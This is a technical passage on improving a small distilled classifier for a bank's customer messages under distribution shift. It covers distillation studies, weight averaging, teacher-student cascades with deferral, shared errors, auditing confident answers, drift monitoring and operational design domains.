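The student misclassifies 22% of the acquired customers' ordinary requests. A detector can't help with these errors because the requests belong to the bank's 20 classes, so the bank needs a better student. It can change the messages the student learns from, the way training uses the teacher's answers, or the weights the student starts with. So far, better training messages and better starting weights have helped more than cleverer ways of using the teacher's answers.

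### What plain distillation already achieves

In the ShiftKD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues compared plain distillation with 15 more elaborate methods, most of which also train the student to copy the teacher's internal features or the similarities the teacher finds between examples. The teacher was ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the student was the smaller ResNet-18. The five datasets include PACS, which changes the style of the pictures, and ColorMNIST, which reverses the colours of the digits.

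| Model | PACS | ColorMNIST | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.6% | 11.9% | 57.8% |
| Small network without a teacher | 76.0% | 11.0% | 53.8% |
| Plain distillation | 81.1% | 12.9% | 56.3% |
| Best of the 15 other methods in each column | 82.1% | 13.0% | 56.3% |
| Worst of the 15 in each column | 73.2% | 9.9% | 50.4% |

Plain distillation closed 2.5 points of the 4-point gap between the small network and the teacher, and no other method did noticeably better on average. On ColorMNIST, where guessing gives 50%, every model failed because it relied on colour. A student is unlikely to learn to ignore colour from a teacher that uses it. Zhang and colleagues also tried a teacher trained to ignore cues like this. In a separate test, that training raised the teacher's accuracy only from 23.8% to 26.6%, and its student's from 10.3% to 11.4%.

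The benefit also varied with the student. On PACS, distillation raised ResNet-18's score by 5.1 points but lowered the score of a network with 0.7 million parameters by 0.7 points. Under shift, the bank's student scored 78% and the small model trained on labels scored 79%, so the student hasn't gained anything from its teacher there, and there may be room for improvement.

### Choosing the inputs

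Whisper is a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. In *Distil-Whisper*, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) used Whisper to transcribe 21,170 hours of speech from audiobooks, phone calls, meetings, the European Parliament and other sources. They then trained a student on the transcripts and on Whisper's token probabilities. The student had half as many parameters as Whisper and ran 5.8 times as fast. The table gives word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

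| Source | Whisper | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube (familiar) | 10.7% | 10.5% |
| News (CHiME-4) | 11.8% | 14.0% |
| Financial meetings (Earnings-22) | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| Narrated Wikipedia (FLEURS) | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Financial meetings (SPGISpeech) | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Average of the four unfamiliar sources | 9.1% | 10.1% |

The student retains most of Whisper's robustness, which is less than Gandhi and colleagues conclude. It matched its teacher on the familiar source but made about 11% more errors than the teacher on unfamiliar ones, so the shift hurt the student more. The result for narrated Wikipedia looks worst, but that test has only two hours of speech from three people.

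Whisper's medium English version, which had no teacher, is about the same size as the student (769 million parameters against 756 million) and averaged 9.5% on the same four sources. The student was about four times as fast, so distillation improved speed here rather than robustness.

When both processed long recordings in chunks, the student and teacher had almost the same error rate (11.6% and 11.7%), but they made different errors. The student inserted fewer words that nobody had said (2.1% against 3.3%) but replaced more words with wrong ones (5.3% against 3.9%). This difference might matter to someone using the transcripts as a legal record.

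Students trained on more audio made fewer errors on unfamiliar validation data, up to a point. The error rate was 13.8% with 435 hours of audio, 7.8% with 3,483 and 7.4% with 13,933, and using the full dataset brought no further gain. Gandhi and colleagues, who ran these experiments, credit the variety of the audio, but the results are better evidence for its quantity. They drew the samples from the whole mixture, so even the small ones covered many sources. Nobody trained a student on the same number of hours from a single source, which would isolate the effect of variety.

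Cleaning the transcripts helped too. Gandhi and colleagues compared Whisper's transcripts with human ones and threw out those that differed too much. Removing the worst 6% cut the error rate on unfamiliar data from 9.1% to 7.5%, and stricter filters lowered it only slightly more, to 7.3%. The bank could similarly drop messages where the teacher's label clearly contradicts a staff label.

The second case comes from pathology, where models turn pictures of stained tissue into features that other software uses for diagnosis. Hospitals use different stains and scanners, which change how the same tissue looks. In *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, Filiot, Dop and colleagues distilled a model with 1.1 billion parameters into H0-mini, which has 86 million, using 43 million patches (small pictures) from 6,093 slides. They took pairs of slides of the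 same tissue and checked whether each patch on one slide had its true match among the ten patches with the most similar features. The table gives the median success rate over pairs of slides. Phikon is the same size as H0-mini and learned from the same slides without a teacher.

| Difference between the slides | Teacher | H0-mini | Phikon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 74% | 86% | 13% |
| Stain | 33% | 32% | 2% |
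| Both | 17% | 18% | 0.4% |

The student, H0-mini, kept all of its teacher's robustness, while Phikon, a control of the same size, had almost none. The two models' training methods also differ, so the teacher may not account for the whole gap, but the gap is very large. Even so, both teacher and student missed the match about two times in three with a new stain.

Predictions made with H0-mini were also more consistent than those made with its teacher. Filiot and colleagues predicted a breast cancer mutation from slides of the same tumours with different stains and scanners. At one hospital, agreement between the predictions (1 would be perfect) was 0.92 for H0-mini and 0.42 for the teacher, with similar accuracy. These data are private, and the researchers own stock in the companies that employ them. The training loss may be one reason for the difference. It trains the student's output for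 one randomly altered copy of a picture to match the teacher's output for another, which rewards the student for ignoring the alterations. The study didn't test this explanation.

Both students learned from a great many examples and kept the same broad task as their teachers. One transcribes English speech of any kind, and the other describes tissue of any kind. These cases are therefore good evidence that small size and distillation needn't destroy robustness, but they provide little evidence about narrow training.

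The bank's sorter has a narrow job, but its transfer set can draw on several sources. The teacher can label old emails, phone call transcripts and the acquired customers' past messages, so staff don't need to label them for training. Once the student trains on the acquired customers' messages, its accuracy on them no longer shows how well it would perform after the next takeover. The bank should keep at least one source out of training to test that.

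Artificially varied training data is easier to obtain but less reliable. In ShiftKD, the best method of automatically altering the training pictures raised the average from 56.3% to 57.3%, while adding random noise lowered it to 45.0%. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed a more targeted approach for images, in which a student learns from a vision-language model using examples generated to be hard.

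### Deciding how far to trust the teacher

Kannangara and Dutta use paraphrases both as extra training inputs and as a check on the teacher. In their method, invariance-weighted distillation, a language model rewrites each training example up to five times, changing features such as sentence structure, formality and length but not the right answer. The teacher answers every version. If D is the average disagreement over all pairs of versions, the example's weight is

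w = exp(−D / τ)

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the weight falls. The weight, rescaled to average 1 over each batch, multiplies the KL term in the distillation loss. The label term keeps its usual weight, so the student relies more on the true label wherever the teacher wavers.

Suppose a customer writes about a payment they don't recognise, and the teacher classifies four of the six versions of the message as "disputed payment" and two as "lost card". Each pair of versions counts as 1 if the classes differ and 0 if they match. Eight of the 15 pairs differ, so D is 0.53. The weight is 0.59 with τ = 1 and 0.005 with τ = 0.1. If the teacher puts all six versions in the same class, the weight is 1. For classification, the real method compares the teacher's full probabilities instead of just its chosen class.

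These are the results for the small DeBERTa student, with accuracy for the first three tests and F1 for the others:

| Test | Plain distillation | With paraphrases | With paraphrases and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (familiar) | 82.0 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| HANS | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| SNLI | 78.3 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| SQuAD-v2 (familiar) | 70.6 | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| NewsQA | 39.5 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| Natural Questions | 28.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |

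The gain on Natural Questions is almost 24 points, and nearly all of it comes from the paraphrases. Across 16 tests on shifted data with two families of student, the weights added less than 2 points on average. They helped most with a Qwen student on Yelp reviews, where they raised accuracy from 77.8% to 83.6%. But plain distillation had scored 84.7% there, so the weights only recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding the paraphrases.

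At τ = 1, most examples had similar weights, so the weighting could hardly have had a larger effect. With 5,000 training questions, reducing τ from 30 to 0.1 raised F1 on Natural Questions from 35.5 to 45.3. Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 examples also raised the weighted DeBERTa student's score on HANS from 52.0% to 68.2%.

The 19-point fall on SQuAD-v2 is serious. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the paraphrases moved the training data away from the original questions. Another possibility is that the student stopped declining to answer. SQuAD-v2 includes questions with no answer, so a student that always answered would lose points there while gaining them on tests where most questions do have one. The paper doesn't break down the scores in enough detail to show whether this happened. A bank that sees this pattern should check how often the student declines to answer before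 relying on the improvement under shift.

A steady teacher can still be unreliable if it consistently relies on a shortcut. Kannangara and Dutta prove that their weights reduce the influence of the teacher's reactions to irrelevant features, but the proof assumes that these reactions average out to zero across the rewrites. Reactions to a consistent shortcut don't. If all six versions of a message keep the transaction reference, and the teacher relies on it every time, D is zero and the teacher's answer gets full weight. The method can catch a suspected shortcut only if the rewrites vary it.

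### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

In adversarial distillation, a student learns to match its teacher on inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Choosing the most robust teacher available often produces a less robust student than a less robust teacher would. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to examples that the teacher can learn robustly but the student can't.

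As in the broken-vase example, the gradient for the right class's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Suppose a picture can only be recognised by a feature too subtle for the student to represent, so the student gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from the picture, which does no harm. If the teacher is 99% sure of the right class, the gradient is −0.49, and training keeps pushing the score up. Because the student can't use the right feature, it memorises random details of the picture instead. As these details gain influence, they outweigh the features that the student had learned properly. Lee and Chung prove this for a simple two-layer network that cannot represent the subtle feature at all.

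They also looked for such examples in real data. They trained 60 models of each design and listed the training pictures that all 60 models of a design got wrong. There were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for the largest network. A label that suits a large student may therefore harm a small one. The teacher's uncertainty on these pictures was a strong indicator of how robust its student would be.

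These findings concern deliberate attacks and may not carry over fully to new customers or new wording. ShiftKD reports a milder example with natural shift. Replacing ResNet-50 with a stronger teacher raised the teacher's accuracy on PACS from 82.6% to 83.3%, but lowered the accuracy of a student trained by plain distillation from 81.1% to 78.8%.

Teachers can also be hard to rank in advance. In *DistillPath*, Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva (2026) distilled four pathology models separately into the same 22-million-parameter student, which averaged 0.764 over seven tasks before distillation.

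| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 0.810 | 0.795 |
| UNI2-h | 681 million | 0.806 | 0.772 |
| H-optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | 0.803 | 0.769 |
| H0-mini | 86 million | 0.784 | 0.771 |

The student distilled from H0-mini did about as well as the one distilled from H-optimus-0, H0-mini's own teacher. Virchow2's student had the highest average, but most of its lead came from a single task. Without that task, the four students' averages lie between 0.781 and 0.786. On a separate set of gene-expression tests, Virchow2's student was the worst of the four and H0-mini's was the best. Kaspar and colleagues ran each distillation only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

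For the bank, this means trying two or three teachers on its own messages. It could also list the training messages that several small models all get wrong and check how confident the teacher is about them. If the teacher is very confident, the bank can train one student with softer labels on those messages and another with the unsoftened labels. There is no settled rule for which labels to soften, since the remedy from Du and colleagues softened those on easy examples and the calibration methods described earlier soften all of them.

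### Starting weights and averaging

Good starting weights can matter more than the choice of loss. In ShiftKD, removing ImageNet pretraining cut accuracy on PACS from 81.1% to 38.2%. Distil-Whisper's student kept a full copy of Whisper's encoder, which turns sound into features, unchanged throughout training. Cutting the decoder, which writes the text, from 32 layers to 2 raised the error rate on unfamiliar data from 5.3% to 7.4%. Halving the encoder as well raised it to 10.5%. A developer who has to remove layers should therefore find out which part of the model its robustness depends on.

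Starting from a pretrained student also saves computing time. Kaspar and colleagues used a small model already trained on pathology images, and each distillation took 24 to 29 hours on one consumer graphics card, compared with 4,350 GPU-hours for H0-mini.

Training can still damage good starting weights, as fine-tuning did with CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues found a simple way to undo much of this. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the original model, θ₀, with the corresponding weight after fine-tuning, θ₁:

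θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

The result is a single model that costs no more to run than either of the others. With α = 0.5, it beat both on familiar and shifted pictures:

| CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original, zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Averaged | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the original model scores an acquired customer's message 6 for "lost card" and 2 for "disputed payment", and the fine-tuned model scores it 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the averaged model chooses "lost card", as the original did. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original CLIP usually had the wider gap between its top two scores on shifted pictures, and the fine-tuned model had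 the wider gap on ordinary ones.

When fine-tuning has changed every layer, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights is not guaranteed to work. Averaging two networks trained from different random weights produces a network that does no better than chance. Averaging seems to work with CLIP because fine-tuning stays close enough to the starting point that accuracy remains high at every point between the original and fine-tuned weights.

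The bank can average the student's weights with those of the model the student started from, but not with the teacher's, which have different shapes. The starting model must already be able to sort messages from a prompt and give its answers in the same form as the student. If the bank instead added a new layer with 20 outputs, the starting model would have no matching layer to average. The starting model needn't be good at the task. CLIP scored below 30% on satellite and wildlife photographs before fine-tuning, and averaging still improved on the fine-tuned model under shift by 3.5 and 6.2 points.

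A later method, *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), has the same aim but changes the training. It uses a language model to list irrelevant features of photographs, such as background and texture, and adds them to CLIP's captions, as in "a photo of a lemon on the beach". During fine-tuning, an extra KL term keeps the model's response to these captions close to the original CLIP's, which makes the model less likely to learn new associations with beaches. For a smaller CLIP model, ordinary fine-tuning gave 81.3% on ImageNet and an average of 59.1% on four shifted sets, while *StarFT* gave 82.9% and 64.4%. A competing method reached 83.1% and 63.7%, so the captions may add little beyond the general benefit of staying close to the original model.

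Both methods were developed on images, so trying them on the bank's sorter would be an experiment, and the gains may not be similar.

### An order for the experiments

The first option to try, where possible, is averaging the student with its starting model, because this needs no training. The bank can test α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in an afternoon. If the student started from random weights or a weakly pretrained model, the next option is to start from a better pretrained one. After that, the bank can try a larger student, since size accounted for 6 of the 10 points in its original comparison.

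After that, the bank should collect real messages from more sources, have the teacher label them, and remove the obvious mistakes. If real messages run short, paraphrases are worth adding, but the bank should check that they haven't worsened accuracy on ordinary messages or the rate of refusals. It can then compare teachers, soften labels or weight examples, and it should compare each weighted student with an unweighted one trained on the same paraphrases. Methods that match the teacher's internal features can come last, because they need access that commercial providers rarely give, and most of them did slightly worse than plain distillation in ShiftKD.

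The bank should also compare learning rates in the first round. Models that Wortsman and colleagues trained with two different learning rates scored within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under shift, so the bank has to compare settings on shifted messages. As with choosing among seeds, the best score will be partly luck, so the bank should use half of those messages to choose a student and then score that student once on the other half.

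## Passing doubtful inputs back to the teacher

The bank can use both models. In a cascade, the student answers the messages it is confident about and passes the rest to the teacher, a step called deferral.

With a cut-off of 0.8, the student defers the 300 shifted messages on which its confidence was about 0.70. It got 178 of these right. If the teacher gets 240 (80%) right, accuracy on the shifted messages rises from 78.0% to 84.2%. The student still answers the 98 messages that it got wrong with a confidence of about 0.97. Deferring them would require a cut-off above that confidence, which would send every message to the teacher.

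The student reads every message, so if it costs s per message, the teacher costs t, and the student defers a share d, the average cost is

s + d · t

Suppose the student costs 1 unit per message and the teacher 20. If the student defers 10% of ordinary messages and 30% of shifted ones, the average cost is 3 units for an ordinary message and 7 for a shifted one. Messages from the new customers gained in the takeover then cost more than twice as much as ordinary ones, but still far less than sending every message to the teacher. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automatic marking, achieved a similar saving, cutting costs by 76% with a cascade of Claude models. But it chose the cut-off on the same data it used for testing, and it warns that a real service needs separate data for choosing the cut-off.

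A deferral curve plots accuracy against the share of messages deferred. These are three curves for the shifted messages:

| Share deferred | Chosen at random | Lowest confidence first | Ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 81.0% | 84.2% | 92.0% |
| 100% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The ideal order defers the 140 messages that only the teacher gets right first and the 40 that only the student gets right last, so a cascade can beat both of its models. When 30% of messages are deferred, the ideal order beats random choice by 11 points, while deferring by confidence beats it by 3.2.

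### When the student's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule. It defers an input x when

P(teacher right on x) − P(student right on x) > c

where c is the gain in accuracy that would justify the cost of calling the teacher. For the bank's low-confidence shifted messages, the gain is 80.0% − 59.3%, or 20.7 points. For the high-confidence ones it is 5.4 points, since the teacher gets 640 of those 700 right and the student 602. On the 100 low-confidence ordinary messages, the student gets 70 right. If the teacher gets 72 right, the gain is only 2 points. With c at 10 points, the bank should defer unsure messages from the new customers but not from its own, although the student's confidence is the same for both.

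Confidence alone gives the best possible curve if it puts inputs in the same order as the student's advantage over the teacher. This happens, for example, when the teacher is equally accurate on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence did about as well as more elaborate rules in ordinary image classification, but fell behind in three situations:

- The larger model was a specialist. When it had trained mainly on pictures of dogs, the small model also deferred other pictures that it found hard, on which the specialist was worse.
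- Some classes had random labels. The small model deferred those pictures, but the larger model could only guess too.
- Class proportions changed. Both models had trained on many examples of some classes and few of others, and the larger one coped better with the rare classes when all classes became equally common.

In the bank's cascade, the student is the specialist, and the teacher can be weak on particular classes. If the teacher misinterprets the bank's use of "charges", passing it those messages could lower accuracy.

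The remedy is to train a small network to predict the teacher's advantage from the student's probabilities. For each labelled message that both models have answered, the training target is 1 if only the teacher is right, −1 if only the student is right, and 0 otherwise. This improved the curve in all three situations, but even a very small network could overfit. Because its only input is the student's probabilities, the network also can't distinguish a confident error from a confident right answer with the same probabilities. The bank could add the message's source as an input.

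### Cascades under shift

In 2024, Arora and colleagues built a cascade for customer requests. Their small model answers each request several times with random parts of its network switched off, and passes the request to a larger model if the answers vary too much. The table gives F1 scores with Claude 3 Haiku as the larger model on the shopping assistant's queries and the forum questions described earlier.

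| Requests | Small model | Cascade | Claude 3 Haiku | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant (familiar) | 0.625 | 0.668 | 0.715 | 48% |
| Forum (unfamiliar) | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.619 | 16% |

Arora and colleagues report that the cascade comes within about 2 points of the large model on average, at roughly half the latency. That average excludes the forum, where the gap is 13 points. The small model most needed help on the forum questions, but the cascade improved results least there, presumably because the small model failed to defer many questions that Haiku would have got right.

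A cascade's design can also limit which errors the larger model corrects. In the system that Zaera and colleagues tested, the larger model couldn't recover a class missing from the small model's three suggestions. The bank should therefore give its teacher the full list of 20 classes.

In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026), Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann tested a cascade of two image classifiers on corrupted pictures. They trained the small model with *Gatekeeper* (2025), a method that raises confidence on right answers and spreads probability evenly over the classes on wrong ones. On uncorrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the cascade was 92.2% accurate, close to the large model's 94.1%.

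With mild noise, the large model was still 84% accurate and the small one 67%, but the small model's confidence had become a poor guide to which pictures to defer. According to Mitra and colleagues, better deferral could have raised the cascade's accuracy by about 19 points. With severe noise on CIFAR-100, both models fell to about 10%, so deferring to the large model could not improve accuracy.

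Gradual changes such as slowly increasing blur caused a less obvious failure, in which the small model became less reliable but deferred fewer pictures to the teacher. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, and the share of pictures it deferred fell from 51% to between 34% and 39%.

Mitra and colleagues also report a tenfold energy saving on CIFAR-100, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The cascade sent 79% of ordinary pictures to the large model, so it could have saved at most about a fifth of the energy needed to run that model on all of them.

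The satellite study by Lehmann and colleagues found the same weakness in confidence scores. Setting aside the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on clear pictures, but the benefit shrank to zero as cloud and other distortions increased, and for the most overconfident models accuracy fell. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also found that models became more confident in wrong answers when inputs differed from the training data, including on tissue images from a new hospital.

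Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Confident or Seek Stronger*. They tested eight language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 14 datasets, and set the cut-offs for each dataset using only the other 13. The resulting curves closely matched those from cut-offs set on the dataset itself. On the 20% of one dataset's questions where it was most confident, a 4-billion-parameter model did almost as well as GPT-4o mini.

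These were general models, so a new dataset was more familiar to them than new customers might be to a narrowly trained student. Their cut-offs also transferred well because, as Chuang and colleagues found, a model's confidence scores had nearly the same distribution on every dataset. A fixed cut-off therefore defers a predictable share of questions, but the bank should worry that this share won't rise much when the questions get harder.

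A router chooses a model from the prompt alone, without waiting for the small model's answer. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on kinds of task missing from their training data. One common design finds the training prompts closest in meaning and uses whichever model did best on them. It scored 0.662 on a measure that combines accuracy and cost, the same as always using one fixed model. The training prompts closest to an unfamiliar prompt came mostly from a single kind of task with a similar topic or format, and were a poor guide to which model would do well. Routing that instead compared prompts by a language model's internal activations scored 0.701.

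Other routers also perform poorly on new tasks. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) reports that two earlier routers averaged 45% and 52% on unseen tasks, though its own router reached 66%. Always using the largest model scored 64.5%. The router in *LLM Router* (2026) lost less than a point when the subject changed from science to the humanities, but 11 points when its training data contained none of the hard exam questions in the test. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, found that few methods had been tested under distribution shift.

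### Errors that student and teacher share

The bank could have the teacher check the student's confident answers too, and trust those on which they agree. For the 700 high-confidence shifted messages, suppose the results are:

| | Teacher gives the same class | Teacher gives a different class |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 582 | 20 |
| Student wrong | 30 | 68 |

The student misclassifies 14% of messages overall, but only 4.9% (30 of 612) of those on which it agrees with the teacher. If the two models made their errors independently, they would choose the same wrong class for less than one message in a thousand. Treating agreement as independent confirmation would therefore greatly overstate the student's reliability.

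Models share errors even when neither learned from the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one collection of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Using a checker from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge other models' answers, found that errors were about as correlated between companies as within them.

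Distillation can add errors that the student wouldn't otherwise make. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their answers. Students almost never made this error before distillation, but those fine-tuned on the teachers' written answers then made it about as often as their teachers.

In on-policy distillation, forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 points within 42 training steps, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points. Reverse KL changes a token's score roughly in proportion to the probability the student already gives it, so it has little effect on an error the student almost never makes. With five times as much training, however, three of eight runs with one student learned the error under reverse KL, and students that had already made it about once in 900 answers learned it within the original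 42 steps.

Some of the students made the error only when they picked tokens partly at random, not when they always picked the most probable one. A bank that tests its reply writer only without this randomness could miss an inherited error.

Matching the teacher more closely also has a drawback. *Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations* (2019) compared ordinary distillation with a method that also matches the teacher's internal activations, on about 40,000 pairs of questions. The closer match cut the student's errors from 1,566 to 776 on pairs the teacher got right, but increased them on pairs the teacher got wrong.

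### Auditing the confident answers

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of a classifier that confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Confidence scores rarely reveal such errors, so someone has to check confident answers against the correct labels.

Disagreements between the two models are the most efficient place to start looking for the student's confident errors. In the table above, the models disagree on 88 of the 700 messages, and those 88 contain 68 of the student's 98 confident errors. A random 88 would contain about 12. The other 30 errors are in messages on which the models agree, so staff also need to label a random sample of those, without seeing either model's answer.

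The two samples can be combined to estimate the student's error rate. Suppose staff label 200 of the 612 agreements and find 10 errors, or 5%. The estimate for all 700 messages is then

(68 + 0.05 × 612) / 700 = 14%

with a margin of error of about ±2 points. Labelling the same number of messages, 288, entirely at random would give about ±3.

Each week, the bank should run the teacher on a random sample of the messages that the student answered itself. Running it on all of them would cancel the cascade's savings, while checking only deferred messages would measure the teacher's accuracy but miss the student's confident errors.

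A random audit measures common errors well but can miss rare ones. If one confident answer in 200 contains a particular kind of error, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of including none, and the bank would need about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends adding a targeted search, and its method found confident errors more often than the model's confidence scores would predict. The bank can target its own search using its list of suspected shortcuts, for example by checking extra messages that contain a transaction reference. It should keep these messages out of the estimate above because they aren't a random sample.

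The audited messages are also useful for training, as are the deferred ones. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) points out that most cascades never learn from deferral, so similar hard questions keep going to the stronger, more expensive model. Its system stores that model's advice and gives it to the weaker model when a similar question arrives. If the bank retrains its student only on deferred messages, however, the training data will leave out the student's confident errors, so the bank should add the audited messages with staff labels.

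### Watching for drift

The bank can measure the deferral rate without labels, so it can check the rate daily. If the student normally defers 10% of 1,000 messages a day, the daily count will almost always fall between 72 and 128. If a fifth of the messages start coming from the acquired bank, the expected count rises to 140, which should trigger an alarm. If only a twentieth do, it rises to 110, and the bank will need totals covering more than a week to detect the change.

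The bank should investigate falls in the deferral rate as well as rises, since the rate fell along with accuracy in the experiments by Mitra and colleagues. It should also track the rate separately for each source and predicted class, because a rise in one can cancel out a fall in another. A steady rate doesn't prove that nothing has changed, because new messages that the student gets wrong with high confidence may not affect it.

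Agreement between separately trained students is another signal that needs no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracy under shift follows a straight line, agreement between pairs of models follows the same line. The bank could therefore fit the line to its students' agreement on unlabelled messages and use it to predict their accuracy. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) warns that models relying on the same shortcut agree more often while they are wrong. If references mislead all five of the bank's students, this method will overestimate their accuracy.

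The weekly audit tests accuracy directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats a shift as harmful only if it raises the average loss too far above its normal level, so harmless changes don't trigger alarms. The bank might set its limit at a 5% error rate among confident answers. Detection can still be slow, however. The calibration monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) caught 96% of cases of one gradual kind of drift but needed an average of 1,919 observations, which would take more than nine weeks to collect at 200 labelled messages a week.

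After an alarm, the bank can make the student defer more while staff investigate. *SHIFT-JEV* sets cut-offs in advance on both familiar and shifted data, and switches to the more cautious one when it detects drift. It tests possible cut-offs from the strictest to the most permissive and stops at the first failure. A cut-off passes if, with 90% confidence, the error rate among accepted answers is below a chosen limit.

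With a 5% limit, the bank's cut-off of 0.8 passes on ordinary messages, where 30 of 900 accepted answers were wrong and the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.2%. It fails on the shifted messages, where the error rate was 14%. If no stricter cut-off passes, the student should stop answering the new customers' messages. The teacher was wrong on about 9% of the shifted messages that the student answered confidently, so sending them all to the teacher wouldn't meet the limit either. The bank would need staff to check some of the teacher's answers.

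## Judging what a passed test shows

Suppose the bank has improved its student, added a scope detector and set up the cascade. It then tests the whole service on 3,000 messages and finds no severe errors, such as a stolen-card report going to a team that can't block the card. Supporters of narrow AI services would find this reassuring, because a service with one small job has less to check. Sceptics would answer that the test covers only the kinds of message somebody thought to include.

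### What a narrow task makes easier

Drexler treats AI systems as services that perform tasks, rather than as minds. Sotala (2020), in an entry on the idea, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Those bounds make the sorter easier to test. It has 20 possible answers, so on messages that belong to its classes it can make only 20 × 19 = 380 kinds of mistake. The bank can go through all 380 before launch and decide which would be severe, whereas nobody could make such a list for the reply writer. For example, sending a stolen-card report to the mortgage team leaves a thief with a working card, while sending a mortgage query to the loans team wastes a few minutes.

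The bank can also limit what the sorter receives, for example to messages in English from customers who have logged in to its app. Every test message has one right answer, so a program can score the results. The student costs a twentieth as much to run as the teacher, so it is cheap to repeat the tests after every change. Staff can also use the teacher to reduce labelling, by labelling the messages on which the two models disagree and only a sample of the rest, as in the audit of the student's confident answers.

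Most of these advantages come from the narrow task, not from distillation. If the bank restricts the prompted teacher to the same 20 answers, the teacher can make only the same 380 kinds of mistake. The student is still cheaper to test, and the bank controls its version, whereas a commercial provider might change the teacher after the bank has tested it.

A bounded service can still have a broad job. Sotala's entry counts superintelligent translation as a service, although it would require a detailed understanding of history, engineering and science. A translator can receive text about anything, so the bounds help its testers much less than they help the sorter's testers.

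### Operational design domains

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its engineers intend it to work. For a driverless taxi, these might be certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the ODD of its machine-learning part. The ODD sets out the operating conditions in more detail. For a camera system that helps pilots land, the operational domain might be daylight, while the model's ODD might specify the sun's height, the image brightness and the distance to the runway. Developers use the ODD to choose training data and later to monitor the data the model receives in use. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based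 Aeronautical Products*, contrast aviation with self-driving cars, whose developers build ODDs from driving scenarios.

EASA is still developing its requirements. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment, which extends the guidance to systems that can operate with no person present (EASA, 2026).

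EASA's guidelines require developers to show that their evidence covers the whole ODD without critical gaps, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). That becomes difficult as the number of conditions grows. Ten conditions with five possible values each have almost 10 million combinations (5¹⁰). A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, but they leave most combinations of three or more untested. Writing the ODD is also hard. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a whole system into an ODD for its machine-learning part.

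The bank could write an ODD for its sorter and decide how to monitor each condition:

| Condition | How the bank can check it in use |
|---|---|
| The customer has logged in to the app | Ordinary code |
| The message has at most 2,000 characters | Ordinary code |
| The message is in English | A language detector |
| The message belongs to one of the 20 classes | The scope detector |
| The message resembles those from a tested source | Distance from known messages, and the weekly audit |

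The test results apply only while all these conditions hold, so the bank needs to know when one no longer does. Ordinary code can check the first two exactly, but checking the other three requires models or people, and both will sometimes be wrong.

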